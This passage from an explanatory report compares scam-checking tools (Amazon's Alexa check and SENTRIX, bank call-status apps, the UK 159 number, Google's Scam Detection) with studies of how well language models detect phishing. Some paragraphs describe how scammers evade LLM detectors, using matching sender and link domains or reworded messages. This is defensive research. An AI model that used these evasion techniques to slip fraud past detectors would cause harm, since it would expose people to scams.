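Amazon said at launch that it automatically reports every message customers ask about to its enforcement team, but in November it mentioned only "suspected scams". If Alexa confirmed a fake message as genuine, staff could still discover the mistake if Amazon reports every query, but they might never see the message if it reports only suspected scams.

Amazon says the reports help it identify new tactics and act against scammers. How much a report helps must depend on what the customer included. Amazon can investigate a caller's number if the customer gives it, but can do almost nothing with a question like "Is this email about my Prime membership real?" Forwarding a fake email is therefore still worthwhile after Alexa has reported the query, because the email contains the link to the scammer's site.

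Once Amazon has a phishing site's address, it can start a takedown, which usually means getting the company that hosts the site or registered its domain to disable it. Amazon says it can now take down reported sites in just a few hours. Its totals have risen:

| Takedowns Amazon initiated | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | More than 55,000 | More than 70,000 | About 27% |
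| Phone numbers | More than 12,000 | More than 14,000 | About 17% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures both cover periods before Amazon launched the Alexa check, so neither year shows what customers' questions to Alexa have contributed. The totals count takedowns that Amazon started, not how many people saw the sites beforehand. A rise could mean that Amazon got better at finding fakes, that scammers made more of them, or both.

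### SENTRIX

Amazon also uses an AI system called SENTRIX to look for phishing sites without waiting for reports. Amazon says the system analyses more than 50,000 suspicious web addresses a week. It starts by monitoring results from search engines such as Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for addresses that look risky.

A large language model then examines each flagged site's text and appearance, including its logos and page layout, and assigns the site a risk level. SENTRIX sends the highest-risk addresses to an outside verification service, where people review them before any takedown. It uses the results of the reviews and takedowns to improve later detection. Amazon says SENTRIX detects potential phishing sites less than 24 hours after they appear.

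The human review is important because most of the addresses probably don't lead to a takedown. At 50,000 a week, SENTRIX would analyse about 2.6 million addresses a year. Amazon's 70,000 website takedowns in 2025 equal only 2.7% of that number, even if all of them came from SENTRIX. At that volume, even a small error rate could threaten many legitimate sites if nobody checked the results.

Amazon credits SENTRIX and similar investments with raising successful takedowns of phishing addresses by more than 10% in 2025. The 27% rise in the table covers takedowns Amazon initiated, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. Amazon has not published the number of successful takedowns or a comparison without SENTRIX, so the system's own contribution is unknown.

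Searching the web can also miss scam sites, because scammers can text links to sites that never appear in search results. This may have happened with the random-looking addresses in the fake recall texts. Customers' reports could give SENTRIX addresses it would not otherwise find.

Amazon has not said that it uses them this way. It does not list customers' questions among the system's inputs, and its announcement of the Alexa check does not mention SENTRIX. Scott Knapp, who speaks for Amazon on both projects, presented SENTRIX as a way to remove sites "rather than waiting for [customers] to report problems". The two projects may share information, but Amazon has described them separately in public.

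### What Amazon keeps

Asking Alexa about a message also leaves a record of the conversation, which customers can manage on the "Review Alexa History" page. Alexa carries conversations between devices, so a question typed on a phone may remain available in the same profile on a Fire TV.

Amazon says it uses this information under its general privacy notice, but its help page for the assistant does not mention the scam check or specify how long Amazon keeps conversations.

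The automatic report may give the enforcement team its own copy of what the customer wrote. Amazon has not said how long the team keeps these reports, or whether deleting a conversation from the Alexa history also deletes the report.

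## Bank apps that show whether the bank is calling

Some banks let customers check a call without describing it. The customer opens the bank's app during the call, and the screen shows whether someone from the bank is on the line. Monzo, a UK digital bank, launched its version, call status, on 6 September 2023.

### Monzo's call status

During a genuine call, the Monzo app shows "Talking to you now" and the staff member's first name. At other times it tells customers to hang up if someone is claiming to be from Monzo. Monzo also asks them to report the call, which they can do by tapping the status (*Making it clear when we’re on a call with you*, 2023).

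The display depends on a link between Monzo's phone system and its app. *Battling Impersonation Scams* (Burner, 2024), a post on Google's blog for Android developers, credits Monzo's in-house technology with making the two easy to connect. The phone system sends the app details of customer service calls as they happen. The app only has to check whether Monzo is on a call with the customer now, so it doesn't need to search old messages or use a language model.

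If the phone is offline, the app shows that it can't verify the call. Monzo advises customers not to speak to anyone claiming to be from the bank until the phone is back online. Waiting does little harm, because a genuine caller can ring back.

Monzo also warns that a scammer may blame a technical fault or claim to be from a specialist team that doesn't appear in the app, and says customers should hang up anyway.

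Monzo arranges every call to a customer in advance through the chat in its app. Customers who know this can reject an unexpected call without checking anything. The call status is more useful to people who don't know the rule, or who are expecting a call from Monzo when a scammer rings.

Monzo originally showed the call status in the app's settings, and said it wanted to put it somewhere easier to find. Its launch post, since updated, describes a banner that appears at the top of the home tab when the customer is on a call. Monzo's help page still directs people to "Privacy & security".

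### What 700 reports a month can show

Monzo says customers make about 700 fraud reports a month through call status. According to Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*, Monzo told the consumer group in early 2026 that customers had made more than 18,000 reports since the feature launched. That averages a little over 600 a month.

Monzo makes a stronger claim on another page, that customers "avoid 700 fraud attempts each month thanks to this feature". A customer's report shows that they used the feature, but not that they would otherwise have lost money. Some may have already recognised the scam and opened the app to report it.

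National figures suggest that many of the Monzo customers who made these reports would have been safe anyway. Even 600 reports a month is 7,200 a year. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, counted 6,016 cases in 2025 in which criminals posing as bank staff or police persuaded someone to send them money. If every report had prevented a loss, Monzo's feature alone would have stopped more of these scams than succeeded across all the banks that report to UK Finance. The comparison is rough because UK Finance's count leaves out scams in which callers steal card details or a passcode and make the payment themselves.

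Burner calls the feature "highly effective" but offers only the 700 monthly reports as evidence. Monzo has not published its customers' losses before and after the launch.

### Starling, Revolut and Nationwide

Other UK banks have since changed where the status appears and how much it shows. Starling Bank's *Starling launches new in-app tool to combat bank impersonation* (2024) announced indicators on both the home screen and the payment screen. The payment screen is a particularly good place because a victim about to transfer money will see the indicator even if they hadn't thought to check the call.

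Starling also shows when it last called the customer, or "We've never called you" if it never has. Starling says it has never called most of its customers. The date of the last call makes the feature slightly more like the Alexa check, because a customer can use the date to check a call that has already ended.

Revolut (2026) launched a banner in January that appears when a customer opens the app during a call, including a voice call made through another app, and warns them if they are not speaking to Revolut. It works automatically on iPhones, but Android users have to turn it on. But people also open their banking app while talking to friends, and if they often see the warning on those calls, they may stop paying attention to it.

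Nationwide (2026), a building society, launched its Call Checker the day before Revolut launched its banner. Members have to open the app's "More" menu to find it. Nationwide also reports that 100,000 people use its Scam Checker and that this prevents £300,000 of losses a month. Scam Checker is an older service in which staff discuss a doubtful payment with the customer, so these figures don't measure Call Checker's use or results.

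### Asking the caller for proof

Barclays and Australia's Commonwealth Bank rely on the caller to verify the call. A Barclays customer can ask the caller to send a notification to the Barclays app. Commonwealth Bank's version is called CallerCheck, and staff can use it on calls to a mobile or a landline, according to the bank's *What is CallerCheck?*

A scammer can't send the notification, but can make up an excuse for not sending it. A live status display is safer in this respect because the customer can check it without the caller's cooperation.

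Commonwealth Bank also uses CallerCheck to identify customers who phone the bank. In theory, a scammer could phone the bank posing as a customer, trigger a genuine notification, and tell the real customer that it proves he works for the bank. The notification would protect the customer only if it made clear who had called whom and the customer noticed.

A live status could fail in the same way unless it counted only calls the bank placed. Showing the staff member's name would not help, because the scammer would be talking to that person and could repeat the name.

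### The 159 number

People in the UK can also hang up and dial 159. An automated message asks which bank they want, and staff at that bank say whether the call was genuine. Stop Scams UK, a group of banks, technology companies and phone companies, launched the number in September 2021. When Stop Scams UK published *159 passes one million calls*, the service covered 21 banking brands and 99.2% of UK current accounts.

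Calling 159 is safer than calling back whoever rang, because the customer chooses where the call goes. It also works without an app. MoneyWeek's *159* describes the number as a way to check suspicious texts as well as calls, while an app's live call status can't check texts.

Hanging up may not be enough, however. Which?'s *Top 10 scam calls plaguing the UK* warns that scammers may be able to keep the line open, so a customer who dials a trusted number straight away is still connected to them. It recommends using a different phone or waiting at least 15 minutes before calling.

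The million calls show that people use 159, but not how many callers had been talking to a scammer or how much money they saved.

### Ending the call automatically

Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a newer Android feature that checks calls that appear to come from a bank, without relying on the customer. If the bank participates and its app is on the phone, Android checks with the app whether the bank is really calling, and ends the call if it isn't. Banks can also list numbers they never use for outgoing calls, and Android ends any call that appears to come from one of those.

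This is the best of these designs for a customer who would never think to check. It covers only spoofed calls, though, because Android has to recognise the number as the bank's before it queries the app. A scammer who rings from an unfamiliar mobile and claims to be from the fraud department would get through. Customers also have to be signed in to the bank's app. Google named Revolut and the Brazilian banks Itaú and Nubank as the first participants.

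### How these designs compare with the Alexa check

| Method | What the customer does | What it can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monzo's call status | Opens the app during the call | A call in progress | The customer doesn't look |
| Barclays and CommBank notifications | Asks the caller to send one | A call in progress | The customer accepts an excuse |
| 159 | Hangs up and dials | Calls and texts that claim to be from a participating bank | The scammer keeps the line open |
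| Google's verified calls | Nothing | Incoming calls that show a participating bank's number | The scammer uses another number |
| Alexa check | Describes the contact | Emails, texts and calls that claim to be from Amazon | The description is too vague |

A live call status avoids the hardest part of Amazon's task, working out which call or message the customer means. Monzo's app shows only whether the bank is calling the customer right now, so the customer doesn't have to describe the call or remember when it came, and everyone in the same situation gets the same answer.

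A bank app's call status feature is much more limited than the Alexa check. It can't check an email that told someone to phone a fake support line, or a voicemail from an hour ago. The Alexa check covers both, which is necessary because many fake Amazon messages are written.

The call status in a bank's app is also little help when the caller poses as someone else. Charlotte Cowles's callers said they were from Amazon, the FTC and the CIA, so a notice that her bank wasn't calling wouldn't have contradicted them. The banner might even reassure some victims, because it would be consistent with a caller's claim to work for Amazon. A customer therefore needs a separate check for each organisation a caller might claim to represent.

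Banks can warn customers at a better time than Amazon can. Many scams end with a transfer, so the victim has to open the banking app to send the money, and a warning there can interrupt someone who is too frightened to stop and check. A customer on the phone to a fake Amazon employee may have no reason to open Amazon's app. But a bank's warning comes too late for a customer who has already read out a passcode, and it won't reach one who is paying with gift cards in a shop.

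### Whether these features reduce losses

The Dutch bank ING has made the most direct claim, saying in *Belgium launch ‘check the call’ fraud feature* (2025) that its call-checking feature "saw helpdesk fraud reduced by 43 percent in 2024". Helpdesk fraud is the Dutch term for scams in which the caller poses as bank staff. ING did not say whether the 43% referred to victims or losses, or how it had separated the feature's effect from other changes that year.

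Across the Netherlands, victims fell by 30% and losses by 20% in 2024, according to Security Management's *Minder slachtoffers bankhelpdeskfraude ook minder geld verloren*, which credits new measures by banks, more alert customers and police arrests. If ING's 43% drop refers to victims, its 2024 total was about 19% lower than if it had followed the national trend. If it refers to losses, the total was about 29% lower. Either would be a good result, but ING's other fraud measures could account for some or all of it.

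The feature also covered only part of 2024, since it launched on 16 April, according to IO+'s *One-touch check to see if you have a bank teller on*. Most of the national fall in losses had already happened by then. Dutch losses peaked at more than €50 million in 2022, and the 2024 figures imply that they had fallen to about €28 million in 2023.

ING also reported that more than 10,000 customers a month used the feature and that 78% of users felt more resilient against fraudsters. Neither figure measures losses, and feeling more resilient could make some people less careful.

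DutchNews.nl's *Banks demand action from Meta, TikTok as fraud losses hit €26m* (2026) reported that the number of victims fell another 14% in 2025, to just under 5,900. The banks attributed the drop to lower daily transfer limits and new ways to check calls. But losses rose from €22.7 million to €25.8 million, according to a document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service. The average loss per victim therefore rose from about €3,300 to €4,400. Call checks may have protected the people who were easiest to protect, leaving fewer victims who lost more on average, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

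In the UK, losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police have fallen every year since 2021:

| Year | Cases | Losses | What launched that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29,406 | £137.3 million | 159 (September) |
| 2022 | 16,948 | £109.8 million | |
| 2023 | 10,594 | £78.9 million | Monzo's call status (September) |
| 2024 | 7,789 | £67.9 million | Starling's indicators (October) |
| 2025 | 6,016 | £55.5 million | |

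About 71% of the fall in losses had happened by the end of 2023, when Monzo's feature was less than four months old. The timing fits 159 better, since cases fell by 42% in the year after it launched, but timing is weak evidence for either. UK Finance thinks publicity campaigns and the warnings customers see while making a payment probably caused the latest fall.

Criminals may also have moved to other scams. UK losses from scams in which victims sent the money themselves rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, and investment scams rose by 40%. Checking whether the bank is calling doesn't protect someone who willingly pays into a fake investment.

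The Australian evidence has the same problem, because several changes happened at once. CommBank's *CBA cuts scam losses for customers* (2024) says the bank used CallerCheck 3.8 million times in the 2024 financial year, but that figure must include routine calls from customers. The bank's scam losses halved that year, and Finextra's *CommBank halves customer scam losses* lists CallerCheck alongside a tool that checks the name on the receiving account, customer education and work with other industries.

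A bank could measure the effect by giving the feature to a random half of its customers first and comparing the two groups' losses. It would need a lot of customers, because few people fall for these calls in a given year. Suppose one customer in 10,000 does. A million customers without the feature would include about 100 victims, and if the feature prevented 30% of cases, a million customers with it would include about 70. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13, so the bank could probably detect the effect. With 100,000 customers in each group, the difference would be ten victims versus seven, which could easily be due to chance.

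Revolut has 12 million UK customers, enough for such a trial, but it turned the banner on for every iPhone user at once. Comparing Android users who turned it on with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who look for a security feature are probably already more careful.

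## AI tools that judge a message by its content

An AI tool can also use content-based detection, which looks for signs of a scam in a message's wording, links, sender and other visible features, without needing anyone's records. It works whichever organisation the scammer imitates, so a single tool could cover a call in which the callers pose as Amazon, then the FTC, then the CIA. But the tool has to infer who sent the message, and a good fake contains many of the same clues as a genuine one.

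### Google's Scam Detection

Google offers Scam Detection on some Android phones. The version for calls checks the conversation as it happens for speech patterns common in fraud. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, all processing takes place on the phone, which doesn't store the audio or send it to Google. Pixel 9 and later phones use Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini model, and older Pixels use other Google models.

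When a scam seems likely, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows an alert with the options "Not a scam" and "End call". The customer doesn't need to suspect anything first, which is a big advantage over the Alexa check. The feature is off by default, and it beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes to tell the other person it is on. It never runs on calls with saved contacts. Google's help page lists the feature for Pixel phones in 12 countries, and Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* adds Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the US.

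The version for text messages is on by default. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, it also runs on the phone, checks texts from people who aren't in the customer's contacts, and offers to report and block the sender. A third version checks notifications from chat apps and marks suspicious ones "Likely scam".

Google has been expanding these features quickly. Simons (2026), in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*, described an optional Enhanced Protection mode for Google Messages that adds analysis on remote servers to the checking done on the phone. In December, Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, reported that Google was extending scam detection worldwide.

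The main published result is that Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. The total includes everything Android blocked or flagged as possible spam or scams, so it doesn't show how many Scam Detection caught or how many were actually malicious. Google also says Gemini Nano outperformed other models in its tests of scam calls. Neither statement gives the share of scams the feature catches or the share of genuine calls it interrupts.

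Google's best example is Majik B., an IT professional in California who got a call that appeared to come from his bank's number, from someone who knew his name and address. A Scam Detection alert made him pause. He hung up and settled the matter by checking his bank's app, which showed no fraudulent charge.

### Asking a chatbot

People can also paste a suspicious message into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask whether it is a scam. The chatbot can use only the text or screenshot they provide and anything it looks up online. The message goes to the provider's servers, so people should leave out passcodes and account numbers. The chatbot answers in ordinary prose, and people can ask it what to do next, which a phone alert doesn't allow.

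A message pasted into a chatbot usually lacks the email headers and may lack the sender's address, so the chatbot often has less evidence than an email provider, even if its language model is much better.

Web searches can fill some gaps but can also mislead. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes how a writer for the New Zealand consumer group checked an email address with Google. AI Overviews, the AI summaries above Google's search results, wrongly identified a scammer's address as legitimate. The writer had followed the usual safety advice to get a second opinion before acting.

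The security company F-Secure built a test for chatbots, described in *AI can answer almost anything but can it spot a scam*. F-Secure collected 840 responses from ChatGPT and Gemini to scam scenarios with warning signs of varying strength. Another model, Claude, scored each response from 0, for helping without any caution, to 4, for opening with a warning and explaining how to stay safe. The scores are useful for comparing how readily chatbots warn people, but a high score wouldn't show that a chatbot can recognise a genuine message, because a chatbot that warned about everything could also score well.

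### How often language models are right

Three studies from 2026 measured how often AI tools miss scams and how often they wrongly flag harmless messages. For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) collected 175,430 scam text conversations that people had posted on Reddit. They gave each to several models with a one-line question, to imitate an ordinary person asking for help. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless conversations. Mistral Fraud, a model trained to detect fraud, wrongly flagged 60.2% of harmless conversations.

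The models did best on scams that follow a template, such as fake postal notices and road-toll demands, and worst on "wrong number" texts that open with friendly chat. This is encouraging for detecting fake Amazon messages, which are usually closer to the template kind. But the harmless conversations were casual chat, and telling a toll scam from a conversation about films is far easier than telling a fake delivery notice from a real one. The 0.5% figure therefore can't be applied to Amazon's messages.

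Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, tested nine models on a harder mix of 2,742 messages from Reddit, image searches and paid volunteers. They labelled 1,295 as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain. With a simple prompt, the best model, OpenAI's o1, recognised 92% of the scams but only 58% of the clean messages. It called the other clean messages scams or uncertain.

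Even expert reviewers could not classify the 802 uncertain messages, 29% of the total, without more information, such as the sender's address. This is the study's most important finding for the comparison with Amazon. A better language model might correct many of o1's mistakes, but it can't recover an address that the customer left out.

These labels also suggest that the miss rates Lu and Butler reported may be too high. Of the 1,270 Reddit posts that Topcuoglu and colleagues kept, all from people asking whether something was a scam, 9% were labelled clean and 34% uncertain. Lu and Butler counted every conversation in their Reddit collection as a scam, so GPT-5 may have been right in some of the cases they counted as misses.

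Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models on 2,000 AI-written emails, half of them phishing. The genuine emails included receipts, shipping updates and service notices, so they are the closest match to Amazon's messages. The models had to decide whether to block each email. Litvak varied the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company gives a model before a customer uses it.

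The results depended heavily on the instructions each model was given. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under one set of instructions and 97% under another. When told to balance safety and convenience, GPT-5.2 caught 81.5% of the phishing emails and blocked 22.2% of the genuine ones. With the best of Litvak's optimised instructions, it caught 93.4% of the phishing emails and blocked 2.0% of the genuine ones. It is therefore hard to predict how well a scam checker will perform just from knowing which chatbot it is built on.

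People also make many mistakes without AI. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants judged 25.3% of phishing emails to be legitimate and 11.2% of legitimate emails to be phishing. The emails differed from Litvak's, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable.

### When scammers change the message

Scammers can adapt once they know what a detector checks. Litvak's optimised instructions required models to check whether an email's links led to the same domain as its sender's address. An email from amazon1.com that links to amazon1.com would pass this check. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of all the phishing emails, but only 30.1% of the 73 in which the sender and link used the same scam domain.

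The rule also produced false alarms. Litvak wrote another 100 genuine emails with links to a different domain, such as one for a shared document or meeting tool, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them. Almost all the genuine emails in the main test had matching domains, so GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 2.0% in a real inbox.

Rewording a scam message can change a detector's result. *SoK* (2025) reports a test in which AI rewrote 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and the detectors' results differed significantly between the versions.

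False alarm rates can also vary with the language of the message. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of genuine emails in English, 17.1% in Chinese and 30.6% in Bangla. The study's detection rates are much less informative, because its percentages imply a test with only nine phishing emails and about 170 genuine ones. Claude caught 88.9% of the phishing emails in English and 100% in Bangla, a difference of one email.

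A large language model lost less accuracy than a smaller, specialised one when tested on messages from a new source. Topcuoglu and colleagues had a security company repeat their test on 59,991 of its own messages. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 59.6%. BERT, an older and much smaller model that the researchers had trained on their own examples, fell from 59% to 39%. General models thus seem to handle unfamiliar scams better, although 60% accuracy is still poor.

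Scammers can also leave very little text to analyse. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 2.9 million phishing emails in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* and found that those with PDF attachments had much shorter messages, because the PDF contained the story. Nearly two-thirds of the PDFs were fake company invoices that asked the victim to get in touch offline, typically by phone. The fake $988 iPad invoice used the same kind of request. The share of all invoice scams asking for offline contact rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. An email like this may contain no link for a tool to check.

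Even when a message contains a link, security companies may not know about it. Lu and Butler looked up 31,288 links from scam texts in VirusTotal, a service that combines results from more than 70 antivirus products. Of these links, 71% had never been analysed by any product, and only about 10% had been flagged by at least one.

### The same 1,000 messages

The table applies Litvak's error rates to the earlier mix of 300 genuine messages and 700 fakes. His models were used to decide whether to block emails, not to advise customers, so the results are only a rough guide. The last row instead uses the NEST-Phish results for people without AI.

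| Who judges the messages | Fakes passed as genuine | Genuine messages flagged | "Genuine" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, balanced instructions | 130 | 67 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2, best optimised instructions | 46 | 6 | 86% |
| People without AI | 177 | 34 | 60% |

With balanced instructions, GPT-5.2 would pass 233 genuine messages and 130 fakes, so more than a third of its reassuring answers would be wrong. Its warnings would be much more reliable, since about 90% of flagged messages would be fake. Customers therefore have more reason to trust a warning from such a tool than an all-clear.

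In the earlier example, 99.7% of the Alexa check's yes answers were right. To match that, a content-based tool that passed nearly all 300 genuine messages could pass no more than about one of the 700 fakes. The best version of GPT-5.2 in the table would pass 46 fakes. The example used invented error rates, so this comparison doesn't show that the Alexa check is more accurate.

### Whether only Amazon can confirm its messages

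Amazon contrasts its check with tools that look for suspicious links or common scam language, and says only Amazon can "definitively confirm" that a message came from its systems. This is more true for some types of message than for others.

The claim is too strong for emails. Gmail already checks Amazon's digital signature without asking Amazon, and anyone with the complete email could do the same. A chatbot can't check the signature from pasted text, because it is in the email's headers.

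The claim is much stronger for texts and phone calls. The customer has no such signature to check, so Amazon's own record is the best evidence available.

Outsiders can also sometimes be certain that Amazon didn't send a message. For example, a chatbot can use Amazon's rule about recall texts to reject one without access to Amazon's log of sent messages. In most other cases, a message's content can make it seem likely that Amazon didn't send it, but only Amazon's log can confirm that.

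A tool that receives only a message's text cannot tell a genuine notice from a scammer's exact copy. If it approves both, it confirms a fake, and if it rejects both, it raises a false alarm.

Record matching has the opposite weakness, because it can't recognise danger in anything Amazon didn't send, or in what someone asks a customer to do with a genuine message:

| Situation | Amazon's record | Content-based tool |
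|---|---|---|
| A scammer copies a real Prime notice word for word | Can separate the two if the customer gives the exact time | Can't separate them by wording alone |
| A caller asks for a genuine passcode | Confirms that Amazon sent the code | Can warn about the caller's request |
| "Amazon" transfers the call to a federal agent | Covers only the first caller's claim | Can analyse the whole conversation |
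| The Prime settlement administrator sends a refund notice | Probably contains no such message | May mistake the unfamiliar address for a scam |

The passcode call is the best argument for content-based detection, because a tool that analyses the call could flag the request no matter who made it.

The two methods work well together. Litvak concludes that better instructions alone probably can't stop scammers who use matching domains, and that models need outside facts, such as how old a domain is. A company's record of its own messages is another source of such facts. Google already combines the two methods on Android, which can check with a participating bank's app whether the bank is calling and can also analyse the conversation. A chatbot could do the same for many companies, but each company would have to let it query its records, and customers would have to prove which accounts were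 theirs.

### Trusting a reassuring answer

A wrong verdict does more harm if people stop thinking once they have it. The best evidence on this is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft trial of its own product in which 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails. Some analysts saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, and others worked without them. Bono deliberately made some of the verdicts wrong.

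| AI verdict | Error without AI | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | 17% | 46% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 48% | 54% |

The false reassurance raised the analysts' error rate by 29 percentage points, while the false warning had no statistically significant effect. The analysts knew that "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, so it was reasonable to give them some weight. Amazon tells customers it confirms a message only when "completely certain", which could make customers even less likely to question a confirmation.

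Correct reassurance helped, however. When the AI rightly called an email harmless, 86% of analysts agreed, compared with 65% who reached that conclusion without the AI. Whether reassurance does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how much damage each mistake does.

Applying Bono's results to the balanced version of GPT-5.2 gives a rough estimate of its effect. The model's 233 correct reassurances would lead to about 49 more correct judgements, and its 130 false reassurances would lead to about 38 more missed scams. At the earlier costs of $1,000 for a scam and $1 for an unnecessary check, the missed scams would cost about $38,000, while the correct judgements would save about $49. With the Alexa check's invented rate of 0.7 false confirmations, the same calculation gives only 0.2 extra missed scams. Ordinary customers may trust an AI more or less than these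 analysts did, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion would probably still hold.

Studies of other groups have also generally found that people follow AI advice even when it is wrong. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot helped 34 people raise fewer false alarms about phishing emails, but they tended to accept its answer when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. The study is small, and each person judged only six emails. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which did not test scams, people who saw an AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones.

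The evidence that reassurance is more persuasive than a warning is weaker. Participants in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) agreed with "Not Scam" verdicts almost as often (84.8%) as with "Scam" verdicts (87.8%). But agreement measures over-reliance only when the verdict is wrong, and Bono's trial tested agreement with wrong verdicts directly.

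However, *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) found that AI help significantly improved people's ability to spot scams. Young participants, who fell for fake job offers more often, trusted the help too little. They rated it less useful than others did, even though it made them more accurate.

Google's call alerts avoid part of the problem because the phone warns about likely scams but never labels a call genuine. The lack of a warning can still reassure someone who expects one. Chatbots carry a greater risk, since a customer who asks "Is this real?" may get a plain yes. A safer answer would be "I can't see any signs of a scam, but I can't tell who sent this", followed by advice to open the company's app or type its web address.
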